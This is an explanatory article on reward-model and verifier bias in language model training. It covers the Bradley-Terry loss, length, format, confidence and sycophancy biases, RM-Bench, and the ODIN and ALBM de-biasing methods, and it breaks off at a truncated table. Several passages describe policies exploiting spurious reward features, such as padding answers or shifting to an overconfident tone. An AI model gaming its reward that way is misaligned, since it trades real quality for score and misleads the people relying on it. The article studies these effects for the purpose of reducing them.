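# De-biasing training objectives for reward and verifier models, and the bias that remains

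## What reward models and verifiers are, and how their bias is measured

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Language model developers use these scores in place of human judgement because people cannot read and rate every response that a training run produces. A verifier has the narrower job of checking whether an answer, or one step in it, is correct or meets a stated requirement. Both kinds of model often give higher scores for spurious features, which are properties that do not make a response better, such as length, bullet points, agreement with the user or a confident tone. Since 2023, researchers have proposed many changes to the training objective (the quantity that training minimises or maximises) to stop scores from depending on these features. They have to test whether a given change removes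 the bias, reverses it or moves it to another feature, and the result depends a good deal on how they measure bias.

### Scores, comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by adding a small layer that turns the network's final hidden state (the vector it has computed by the end of the response) into a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents this as the standard design. The model is trained on comparisons, in which a human or machine annotator reads two responses to the same prompt $x$ and picks one, giving a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.

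To get from picks to scores, developers use a model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each contestant has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and the chance that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, the chance depends only on the difference $r_i - r_j$, passed through the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual pick:

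$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1. The difference is 1, so the sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training changes the network's weights to raise the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability, so it is about 2.7 times larger in the second case.

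The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to a separate constant for each prompt. This matters when anyone compares scores across prompts.

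### Verifiers and judges

An outcome verifier checks only the final answer. For mathematics and code, it can be an ordinary program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs unit tests. Where no such check exists, developers train a model on examples of right and wrong answers. A process reward model scores every step of a solution, so it can flag a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Users then have to combine the step scores, for instance by taking the lowest or multiplying them.

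An LLM judge is a language model that receives written instructions and one or more responses and returns a grade or a preference, often with reasons. Generative reward models are similar, and they write a critique first and derive a score from it. They can be harder to train than scalar reward models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which collected human preference data and trained reward models on it, generative training failed when it started from an ordinary chat model and worked only when it started from a model that already reasoned before answering.

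### How the scores are used

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model or verifier. A system samples N responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, and only the ranking among responses to the same prompt matters.

Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, written $\pi$. The usual objective is the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy as it stood before this stage of training:

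$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the drift, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises it. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At $\beta = 1$, a response that scores one point above another gains a factor of 2.7 in relative probability, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is 7.4. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies.

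Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) both move a policy towards that optimum. PPO trains a second network to predict the score a response will earn, makes responses that beat the prediction more likely, and limits how far the policy can move in one update. GRPO has no second network and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each response's score. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 become advantages of −2, −1, 0 and 3, which the standard version divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average also cancels any constant added to every score for the same prompt.

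Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy's own probabilities. The policy then has an implicit reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big],$$

in which the last term depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Leaving that term aside, a response that training has made four times as likely has an implicit reward of 0.14 at $\beta = 0.1$. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one at a time), and a longer response has more terms in the sum. Length can therefore enter the implicit reward through the arithmetic as well as through the data.

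### The main biases and how preference data teaches them

Length bias is a difference in score caused by the number of words when correctness is the same. It usually favours long answers, but penalising correct long answers is also length bias. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines format bias similarly, as a difference in score between responses with identical content because one uses Markdown (the markup for headings, bold type and lists) and the other is plain text. A reward model is sycophantic when it gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user's stated view, whether or not that view is right.

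Confidence bias is extra credit for assertive wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) write that an unbiased model that is competent at the task would rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. With position bias, the result depends on where an answer appears, for example first or second in a judge's prompt. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own text, or text from closely related models, above equally good text from other sources. Fein and colleagues found a similar effect in scalar reward models, whose scores rose or fell when a response resembled the style of particular language models.

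Making a wrong answer slightly longer can raise its score above that of a correct one. In *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave one such model three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct sentence, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same sentence, made wrong by replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", scored 4.47. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong one and a 45.5% chance of beating the long wrong one.

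Reward models learn mainly from preference data. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used 3,200 human-written comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The chosen response was the longer one in 1,894 pairs and the shorter one in 1,083, and in the remaining 223 the two differed by fewer than ten words. On the pairs with a clear difference in length, a reward model that could detect only which response was longer would be right 64% of the time by always choosing the longer one. It would minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs by scoring the longer response 0.56 points higher, which lowers the loss from 0.693 (pure guessing) to 0.656. A real reward model can use many other features, but it can still reduce its loss by favouring length, which is far easier to detect than a subtle factual error. The loss does not take into account why the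 annotator chose a response.

Other biases enter the same way. In their survey of published evidence, Lamparth and colleagues cite findings that human annotators mark down expressions of uncertainty, miss more factual errors when the text sounds assertive, and tend to pick responses that match the user's beliefs. Developers can also add bias when they assemble pairs. If a strong model writes all the better responses and a weak one all the worse responses, as Liu and colleagues observed of earlier benchmarks, the better response in every pair has the strong model's style.

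Length can still be a useful signal. A longer answer may be better because it contains more, and the right length often depends on things outside the prompt. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a user who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could want a few sentences or several pages. An objective that removes all influence of length will also remove some real information.

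### Four things that can happen to a bias

A reward model with a length bias might add half a point for every extra 100 words when answers are equally good. A de-biasing method removes this bias if it brings the effect to zero without disturbing anything else. If it only reduces the effect to 0.2 points, part of the bias remains. The method can also overcorrect and create a bias in the opposite direction, so that the model subtracts, say, 0.3 points per 100 words. Fein and colleagues found such reversals in several recent reward models whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity. The length effect might also disappear while a policy trained on the new score picks up a different spurious feature, as when a length penalty left one model overconfident.

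Residual bias is the bias that remains after a correction. Overcorrection means that the correction reverses the bias or destroys useful information, and bias substitution means that the bias shifts to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues give a more formal classification, based on how the trained policy's features and true quality change. A single method can produce more than one of these results, on different reward models or kinds of prompt.

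### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

The easiest way to measure length bias is to correlate score with length. The pooled correlation uses all responses to all prompts, while the within-prompt correlation compares only responses to the same prompt and then averages over prompts. The two can have opposite signs. For example, if one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words with scores of 2 and 1, and another has answers of 500 and 600 words with scores of 6 and 5, the pooled correlation is about 0.88 but the within-prompt correlation is −1.

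| Prompt | Words | Score | Score after a pooled length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | 1.12 |
| A | 200 | 1 | −0.76 |
| B | 500 | 6 | 1.59 |
| B | 600 | 5 | −0.29 |

Within each prompt, the correlation between length and reward is −1 because the shorter answer gets the higher reward. Over all four answers, the correlation is about 0.88, which could be mistaken for a strong bias toward long answers. This positive correlation comes entirely from the difference in rewards between the prompts. That difference may be meaningless, since the Bradley-Terry loss does not change when a constant is added to all of a prompt's rewards.

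The last column shows the result of correcting for length using the pooled figure. The best-fit line through the four data points rises by 0.88 points per 100 words. Subtracting it brings the pooled correlation to zero, so an audit of that correlation would record a success. But within each prompt, the shorter answer's advantage grows from 1 point to 1.88, and this is the only length preference that best-of-N or GRPO can act on.

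Real reward models show a milder version of this effect. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt, scored them with five reward models and applied a published calibration that subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when responses to all prompts were pooled, but rose slightly within prompts, from 0.103 to 0.116.

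The within-prompt figure better predicts the effects of selection and training. It does not prove bias on its own, though, because longer answers really are better for some prompts.

### Edited pairs

A more direct test changes one feature and holds the rest of the response fixed. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 responses in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the words. The format bias for a prompt is the score of the Markdown version minus the score of the plain one.

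Length is harder to isolate, because adding words also changes the content. Fein and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer's correctness does not depend on its length. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often a reward model scored each correct version above the wrong answer. An unbiased model should do equally well with both versions. A model that does better with the verbose version rewards length, and one that does worse penalises it. The sign of the gap therefore shows whether a bias remains or has reversed, which cannot be determined from a benchmark's overall accuracy.

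To test the effect of confidence, the same researchers compared "The answer is …" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". To test for position bias, researchers swap the order of two answers and check whether the verdict changes. Self-preference is the hardest of these to measure because a judge's own answers may deserve their high ratings, so a fair test needs an independent measure of quality.

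### The RM-Bench splits

RM-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, pairs correct with incorrect responses in chat, code, mathematics and safety, and varies the style of both. For most pairs, GPT-4o wrote both responses, so that a difference in model strength would not reveal which was correct. Each response has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. Comparing every version of the correct response with every version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits.

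| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct response gets the higher score. The correct response has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the two styles match on the Normal split, and the wrong response has the more elaborate style on the Hard split. A model that relied only on substance would do about equally well on all three. In 2024 the highest-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, reached 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. Its average was 70.1%, but its Hard score was below the 50% expected from random guessing. Those figures are now old, but the dependence on style has persisted. In 2026 Sun and colleagues raised Hard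 accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models by suppressing only internal features linked to Markdown.

The splits measure length bias imperfectly. GPT-4o produced the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, so they have less content as well as fewer words. The Normal split doesn't match length exactly either. In the chat domain, the detailed wrong responses average 406 tokens and the detailed correct ones 351, so a length bias can lower a model's accuracy somewhat even on that split. If a de-biased model gains on Hard but loses on Easy, we can't tell from those changes alone whether it has stopped using style or begun to penalise it. A higher score on Hard than on Easy would be a fairly clear sign that it penalises style.

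### What a trained policy does

Correlations, edited pairs and RM-Bench all measure bias on an audit distribution, a fixed set of responses collected in advance. Optimizing a policy against the reward model produces a different set, the policy-induced distribution, which consists of the responses the policy writes once it has learned to score well. A reward model can pass every test on the audit distribution and still reward something undesirable in the policy's responses, because the audit did not include the responses that expose the fault.

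Evaluators can test whether a bias moves into the policy's behaviour by using the corrected reward model for best-of-N or a short run of PPO or GRPO, then examining the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, expressed confidence and sycophancy, along with a measure of real quality such as accuracy on questions with known answers. They also recommend repeating the test from two reference models of different origin. The test takes much more compute than scoring stored pairs, but it is the only one of these measurements that can detect this effect.

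Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so researchers generally use a judge. In the commonly used AlpacaEval, an LLM judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. Because the judge tends to favour long responses, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two responses (*RainbowPO*, 2024). It then sets the length difference to zero and recomputes the win rate. If the fitted terms for some comparison were 0.2 for the model and 0.6 for its response's extra length, the predicted chance of winning would be $\sigma(0.8)$, or 69%, and the length-controlled figure would be $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

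The adjustment greatly reduces the effect of asking a model for shorter or longer answers, but does not eliminate it. When its developers told GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or as detailed as possible, the raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Yuan and colleagues later trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits. When they changed only the limit, its length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%.

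Part of that movement may be real, since a very tight limit forces a model to leave out useful material. The regression also needs both long and short responses from each model to separate length from quality, and AlpacaEval does not check for this, a problem that *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises about its own results. If a model's answers are always several hundred words longer than the baseline's, the adjusted figure is an extrapolation to equal length. The adjustment does not correct the judge's other biases, such as a preference for confident prose. So when a de-biased reward model yields shorter answers and a length-controlled win rate two or three points higher, the change in length could account for the whole gain.

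## ODIN and ALBM: a separate output for length

One family of de-biasing methods lets a reward model use length to predict annotators' choices, but gives length a separate output. During training, this extra output accounts for the annotators' preference for long responses, so the main output can score everything else. Developers then discard the extra output or, in a later variant, keep it with a weight that depends on the prompt.

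### A small model that absorbs the bias

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models side by side. They used a product of experts, a technique from 2002 that multiplies the outputs of several models. Their main expert was a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the second was a much smaller one with 560 million. The combined score is

$$\hat r(x,y) \propto r_\phi(x,y)\, r_\psi(x,y),$$

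where $r_\phi$ is the main expert's output and $r_\psi$ the small one's. Both experts learn together from the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined score. Only the main expert supplies the reward when PPO begins.

To see why this might help, suppose the small expert gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning in every pair, and the main expert is still undecided. Multiplying the two leaves the probability at 80%. If the annotator picked the longer response, the gradient on the main expert is proportional to 0.2, compared with 0.5 without the small expert. If the annotator picked the shorter response, it is proportional to 0.8. The main expert therefore learns most from the pairs in which the annotator picked the shorter response.

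The loss has no term for length, however. To keep the small expert from learning much besides length, Shen and colleagues gave it fewer parameters and a higher learning rate, which tend to favour simple patterns. They also added random noise to its input, which blurs the meaning of the words but doesn't change how many there are.

This partly worked. On human comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, the Pearson correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for one built on LLaMA, and from 0.18 to 0.15 for one built on Alpaca. PPO with the ordinary reward model raised the average length of an Alpaca policy's responses from 513 to 689. With the corrected model, the average rose to 586, so the method prevented a little over half of the increase. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the corrected model to the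 one trained with the ordinary model 57% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Shen and colleagues write that the method reduces length bias without necessarily eliminating it.

It is less clear what the small expert learned. A policy trained on that expert alone reached an average length of 684, almost the same as with the ordinary reward model, so the expert had certainly learned to favour length. But in the BLOOMZ experiments the small expert also agreed with the annotators on nearly 67% of test pairs, within a percentage point of the main expert, so it had probably learned a good deal besides length. Training pushes the main expert less to learn anything the small one already predicts, and that information is lost when developers discard the small expert.

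### ODIN's loss

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, replaced the second model with a second output and wrote into the loss what that output should learn. An ODIN reward model has one network with two heads. Each head is a linear layer that computes a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden state. The quality head produces $r^Q$ and the length head produces $r^L$. The ranking loss is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to their sum:

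$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log\sigma\big(r^Q(x,y_c) + r^L(x,y_c) - r^Q(x,y_r) - r^L(x,y_r)\big).$$

A second term separates the heads. Let $\ell(y)$ be the number of tokens in a response and $\rho$ the Pearson correlation over a training batch. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_L(y) = \big|\rho\big(r^Q(x,y),\,\ell(y)\big)\big| - \rho\big(r^L(x,y),\,\ell(y)\big).$$

The absolute value term pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero, whether that correlation is positive or negative. The other term pushes the length head's correlation with length towards 1. This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head is uncorrelated with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it.

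The third term acts on the weights of the two heads, $W_Q$ and $W_L$:

$$\mathcal{L}_O = \big|W_Q W_L^{\top}\big|.$$

The orthogonality term is zero when the two weight vectors are perpendicular, which means the heads use different directions of the hidden state. Their outputs can still be correlated. If two entries of the hidden state both grow with length and each head uses a different one, both scores will rise with length. Separating quality from length therefore depends mostly on the correlation term.

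The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L \mathcal{L}_L(y_c) + \lambda_L \mathcal{L}_L(y_r) + \lambda_O \mathcal{L}_O.$$

Chen and colleagues set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1. They also normalised the two weight vectors, because otherwise training could satisfy both penalties by shrinking the quality head's weights to zero. Reinforcement learning uses $r^Q$ alone.

### A batch of four pairs

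The made-up batch below has four prompts. The longer response won for A, B and C, and the shorter one won for D. Each cell gives the chosen response's value first, then the rejected response's value.

| Prompt | Tokens | Quality head | Length head | Sum | Lead of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 100 | 1, 0 | 1.0, 0.5 | 2.0, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 300, 200 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.0 | 2.5, 2.0 | 0.5 |
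| C | 400, 300 | 2, 0 | 2.0, 1.5 | 4.0, 1.5 | 2.5 |
| D | 100, 200 | 2, 1 | 0.5, 1.0 | 2.5, 2.0 | 0.5 |

The four leads give ranking losses of 0.20, 0.47, 0.08 and 0.47, averaging 0.31. The length head adds half a point per 100 tokens, so its correlation with length is 1. The quality head's correlation with length is zero among the four chosen responses and among the four rejected ones, so each length term is −1. If the weights are perpendicular, the total loss is 0.31 − 2 = −1.69.

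An ordinary reward model with a single output could produce the same sums and would have the same ranking loss. Its scores would correlate with length at 0.75 over the chosen responses and 0.58 over the rejected ones. The two length terms train the model to move the length-related part of the score into the length head.

Without the length head, the quality head still scores the chosen response higher for A, C and D. It scores the two responses in B equally, because the chosen response's half-point lead came entirely from length. For D, the lead grows from half a point to a full point because the chosen response, which is shorter, no longer loses points for its length.

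### What Chen and colleagues reported

Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model and two versions of ODIN from Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant. The ordinary model matched the annotators' choices on 70.1% of test pairs, and its score had a 0.45 correlation with length. With the length term alone, ODIN's quality head had the same accuracy and a correlation of −0.05. Adding the orthogonality term brought the correlation to −0.03 and accuracy to 69.2%. Two measures of rank correlation also fell almost to zero, although the loss penalises only the Pearson correlation. The correction reduced accuracy by at most a point, on data in which the longer response was chosen 66% of the time.

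They then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces PPO's second network with the score of the policy's most likely response. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of Vicuna-7B. Each policy's win score is 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts, so 150 wins and 90 losses would give 70.

Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the ODIN paper trained many policies with different settings and plotted the best win score at each average length. ODIN scored higher than the ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens upwards, under both algorithms. (Vicuna's answers averaged about 220 tokens.) The ordinary reward model had the larger tuning budget, which included runs that limited extreme rewards and runs that subtracted a fixed penalty per token.

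Eight college students also compared pairs of policies matched in response length at about 230, 245 or 260 tokens. They preferred the ODIN policies to ones trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and ODIN's advantage grew with length. The ODIN policies' scores changed little on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, except for a gain of about two points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model gained about one point on TruthfulQA.

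This is stronger evidence than a plain win rate because the answers compared have the same average length, so a judge's preference for long answers cannot explain the difference. But the evidence comes from one base model and one preference dataset, and the direct comparisons between policies include only one alternative method, a length penalty.

### Two retests of ODIN

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, retrained ODIN on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions that mostly need a paragraph or more. They also started from Vicuna-7B. ODIN again removed nearly all of the correlation between score and length, which fell from 0.51 to −0.07, but accuracy fell more this time, from 62.2% to 57.9%.

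The ODIN policy did not outperform the policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy's answers in 28% of comparisons and the other policy's in 31%, with 41% ties. Even with 500 test prompts, the standard error of that three-point gap would be about 3.4 points, so the gap does not show that ODIN did harm. The ODIN policy's answers were also about a fifth shorter, averaging 206 against 261. If GPT-4o shares the usual preference of LLM judges for longer text, the comparison was biased against ODIN. Someone who wanted shorter answers of the same quality could count the result as a success, but it does not reproduce the gain in quality that Chen and colleagues reported.

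In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) found a much worse result for ODIN. They rebuilt it on OpenLLaMA-3B, a smaller and weaker model than Vicuna-7B, and compared the trained policies with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval. The ODIN policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.19%, against 18.97% for the policy trained on an uncorrected reward model, and its answers were half as long.

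But the policy that both runs started from had already scored 16.97%. PPO with the ODIN reward lowered that score, which suggests that the reward model had learned little about quality. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, ODIN's accuracy was between 48.5% and 51.4% in all four categories, where guessing gives 50%. The uncorrected model averaged a similar 48.6%, but its accuracy was 71.8% on ordinary chat and much lower on safety and reasoning, so it had learned something that helped on chat.

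The re-implementation may have failed, for instance because a 3-billion-parameter model could not learn much once the loss had removed length as a signal. The RewardBench average doesn't show whether it failed, since two reward models that Kim and colleagues trained with their own method also averaged close to 50% but produced much better policies. There was also little verbosity to correct in this setup. Although the uncorrected reward model strongly favoured long responses, PPO barely changed the policy's average response length, which went from 2,061 before training to 2,048 after.

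One part of the experiment does support ODIN. Kim and colleagues collected human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, and kept those in which the winning answer was clearly shorter. The uncorrected reward model agreed with the voters on 24.9% of these pairs and ODIN on 46.3%. ODIN removed most of the preference for long answers, but it did no better than chance on these pairs.

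### The objection that length carries information

If length is partly a sign of quality, a quality head whose scores don't correlate with length should be less accurate, because it scores thorough answers lower than they deserve.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song et al., 2024) gives experimental support for this objection. The paper splits the quality that a judge perceives into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and it normally grows with length. The paper estimates it with conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt).

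GPT-4 wrote answers to the AlpacaEval instructions in several ways and then judged them against its ordinary answers. Repeating an answer three times added length but no information, and these answers won less than half the time. So did answers padded with broad, unrelated detail. GPT-4 preferred answers it had been asked to make comprehensive over its ordinary ones, and its ordinary answers over concise ones. A prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

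The experiments show that GPT-4 does not simply count words, but they don't show that readers want all the extra information. In one case from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 575 words about whether a tweet was offensive, while human readers preferred a much shorter one. GPT-4 is also a large language model, and a reward model with less capacity may be more likely to overrate padded answers, as in the Schrödinger's cat example from RM-Bench.

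### ALBM: weighting length by prompt

Bu and colleagues take the objection as their starting point. They argue that a request such as "Explain to me like I'm five" calls for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy, and that ODIN suppresses length equally for both. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps the length head after training and adds a third head that reads only the prompt. The final score is

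$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\, r^L(x,y),$$

where $w(x)$ is the third head's output. If the length head adds half a point per 100 tokens, an answer with 200 extra tokens gains 0.8 points on a prompt with a weight of 0.8 and only 0.1 points on a prompt with a weight of 0.1. ODIN's quality score corresponds to a weight of zero on every prompt.

The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_{DR}\mathcal{L}_{DR} + \lambda_{EL}\mathcal{L}_{EL} + \lambda_{IL}\mathcal{L}_{IL}.$$

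$\mathcal{L}_R$ is the Bradley-Terry loss on the combined score, and it trains the prompt weight. $\mathcal{L}_{EL}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{IL}$ are ODIN's correlation and orthogonality terms. The new term, $\mathcal{L}_{DR}$, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the quality head and the length head separately, so each must predict the annotators' choices by itself. The extra heads make scoring a response only 0.75% slower.

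On WebGPT, ALBM agreed with the annotators on 63.2% of pairs, one point more than the uncorrected reward model and five points more than ODIN. The policy trained on ALBM won 37% of comparisons with the policy trained on the uncorrected model and lost 28%. Bu and colleagues also split the comparisons into length-sensitive and length-neutral ones. The table below gives wins and losses against the uncorrected model's policy, whose answers had an average length of 261.

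| Reward model | Average length | All | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 206 | 28%, 31% | 26%, 40% | 30%, 22% |
| ALBM | 228 | 37%, 28% | 40%, 30% | 34%, 26% |

On length-neutral data, both methods beat the uncorrected policy by 8 points. ALBM's advantage over ODIN comes entirely from the length-sensitive data, where ODIN lost to the uncorrected policy by 14 points and ALBM beat it by 10. The argument about prompts predicts this pattern. The pattern would also appear if GPT-4o generally preferred longer answers on such prompts, since ALBM's answers were longer than ODIN's. But that preference cannot explain why ALBM beat the uncorrected policy, whose answers were even longer. Training on length-balanced data, the other correction in the experiment, did worse than both methods, with 25% wins and 45% losses.

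Another experiment tested the prompt weight more directly. Bu and colleagues took comparisons from several kinds of Reddit forum, including academic, cooking and legal advice. They lengthened the chosen responses and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much each reward model's accuracy changed. The edits changed the ODIN model's accuracy less than the uncorrected model's. ALBM's sensitivity varied between forums, roughly in line with how strongly human ratings on each forum correlated with length.

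Matching human ratings captures the annotators' bias as well as their real needs. If annotators overrate long answers to explanatory prompts, the ranking loss will train the third head to do the same. When a prompt has a large weight, the length head rewards added information and padding alike, even though padding lost in Hu and colleagues' experiments. ALBM therefore restores the incentive to write at length on the prompts where it treats length as useful. The quality head could counteract this by scoring padding lower, but Bu and colleagues do not isolate that case.

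They also found in preliminary experiments that not every model and dataset produces a policy that exploits length. ALBM's gain on WebGPT may not carry over to a setup like Kim and colleagues', where ordinary PPO left length unchanged.

### What a correlation near zero leaves open

In both Chen and colleagues' experiment and Bu and colleagues' retest, ODIN brought the correlation between the quality score and length close to zero. Over the test set as a whole, the score no longer rises or falls steadily with length, so a policy can't raise its reward through a general tendency for longer responses to score higher.

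ODIN's correlation is a pooled one, however. Training computes it over the chosen responses in a batch, which mostly answer different prompts, and separately over the rejected responses. The quality head can therefore reach a correlation of zero by shifting each prompt's overall level of scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, while it goes on preferring the longer answer every time. The earlier batch can be rescored to show this:

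| Prompt | Tokens | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200, 100 | 1, 0 |
| B | 300, 200 | 4, 3 |
| C | 400, 300 | 1, 0 |
| D | 100, 200 | 2, 3 |

The longer answer scores one point higher for every prompt, but the scores have zero correlation with length among the chosen responses and among the rejected ones. Both length terms are therefore at their minimum of −1. Best-of-N with this quality head would pick the longer answer each time. The ranking loss would be higher than before, at 0.58, but only because this quality head's scores do not depend on content. The ranking loss applies to the sum of the two heads, so it does not prevent the quality head from capturing some of the length preference.

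Chen and colleagues' figures suggest that something of the kind happened. On test pairs where the chosen response was longer, accuracy was 86.8% for the ordinary reward model and 82.4% for ODIN. Where the rejected response was longer, accuracy was 39.3% for the ordinary model and 45.4% for ODIN. The annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, so these accuracies imply that the ordinary model scored the longer response higher in about 78% of all pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. The correlation with length fell by more than 90%, but the excess preference for the longer response fell only from about 12 percentage points to 7. Part of the remaining excess could be legitimate, if the longer responses had merits that the annotators overlooked.

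On WebGPT the leftover bias seems to run the other way. Bu and colleagues formed two groups of pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The uncorrected model failed on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones, which fits a model that favours length if the longer response usually won in the first group. ODIN failed on 45% and 39%, which suggests a slight preference for shorter answers. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection. ALBM failed on 30% and 47%, so it still leaned towards longer answers. The two models' pooled correlations with length were nearly the same, at −0.07 for ODIN and −0.02 for ALBM, even though they leaned in opposite directions.

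A better check correlates the score difference between the chosen and rejected responses with their length difference, across all pairs. Taking differences cancels any constant specific to the prompt. The correlation is 1 in the rescored batch and 0 in the original batch.

Pearson's coefficient also detects only straight-line relations. A score that peaks at 300 tokens and falls off evenly on both sides has zero correlation with length, but a policy trained on it would still learn to produce responses of about 300 tokens. The rank correlations Chen and colleagues report would miss this too. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) criticises earlier corrections for assuming a linear relation or leaving its form unspecified, and fits a curve instead.

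The responses in the test set may also differ from those a trained policy writes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, some of the ODIN policies wrote responses averaging 260 tokens, 40 more than the model they started from. The longer responses might have been better, or the policies might have learned to write long responses that the quality head overrates. We can't tell which from the correlation on stored responses.

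The policy evaluations of ODIN and ALBM covered length, win rates and, for ODIN, a few benchmarks, so they could have missed a shift to other features. For example, a policy that had replaced length with a more confident tone could have done well on all of these measures, because LLM judges may reward confidence too. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and found none that measured the confidence of the trained policy's responses.

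## FiMi-RM, DIR and invariance penalties: making the score independent of a feature

ODIN's loss penalises only linear relations between score and length. Several later methods aim for independence, a stricter condition under which a feature such as length gives no information about the score. They differ in which kinds of dependence they can detect and in what happens to useful information that varies with the feature.

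### Zero correlation without independence

Suppose five equally common responses have these lengths and scores:

| Tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
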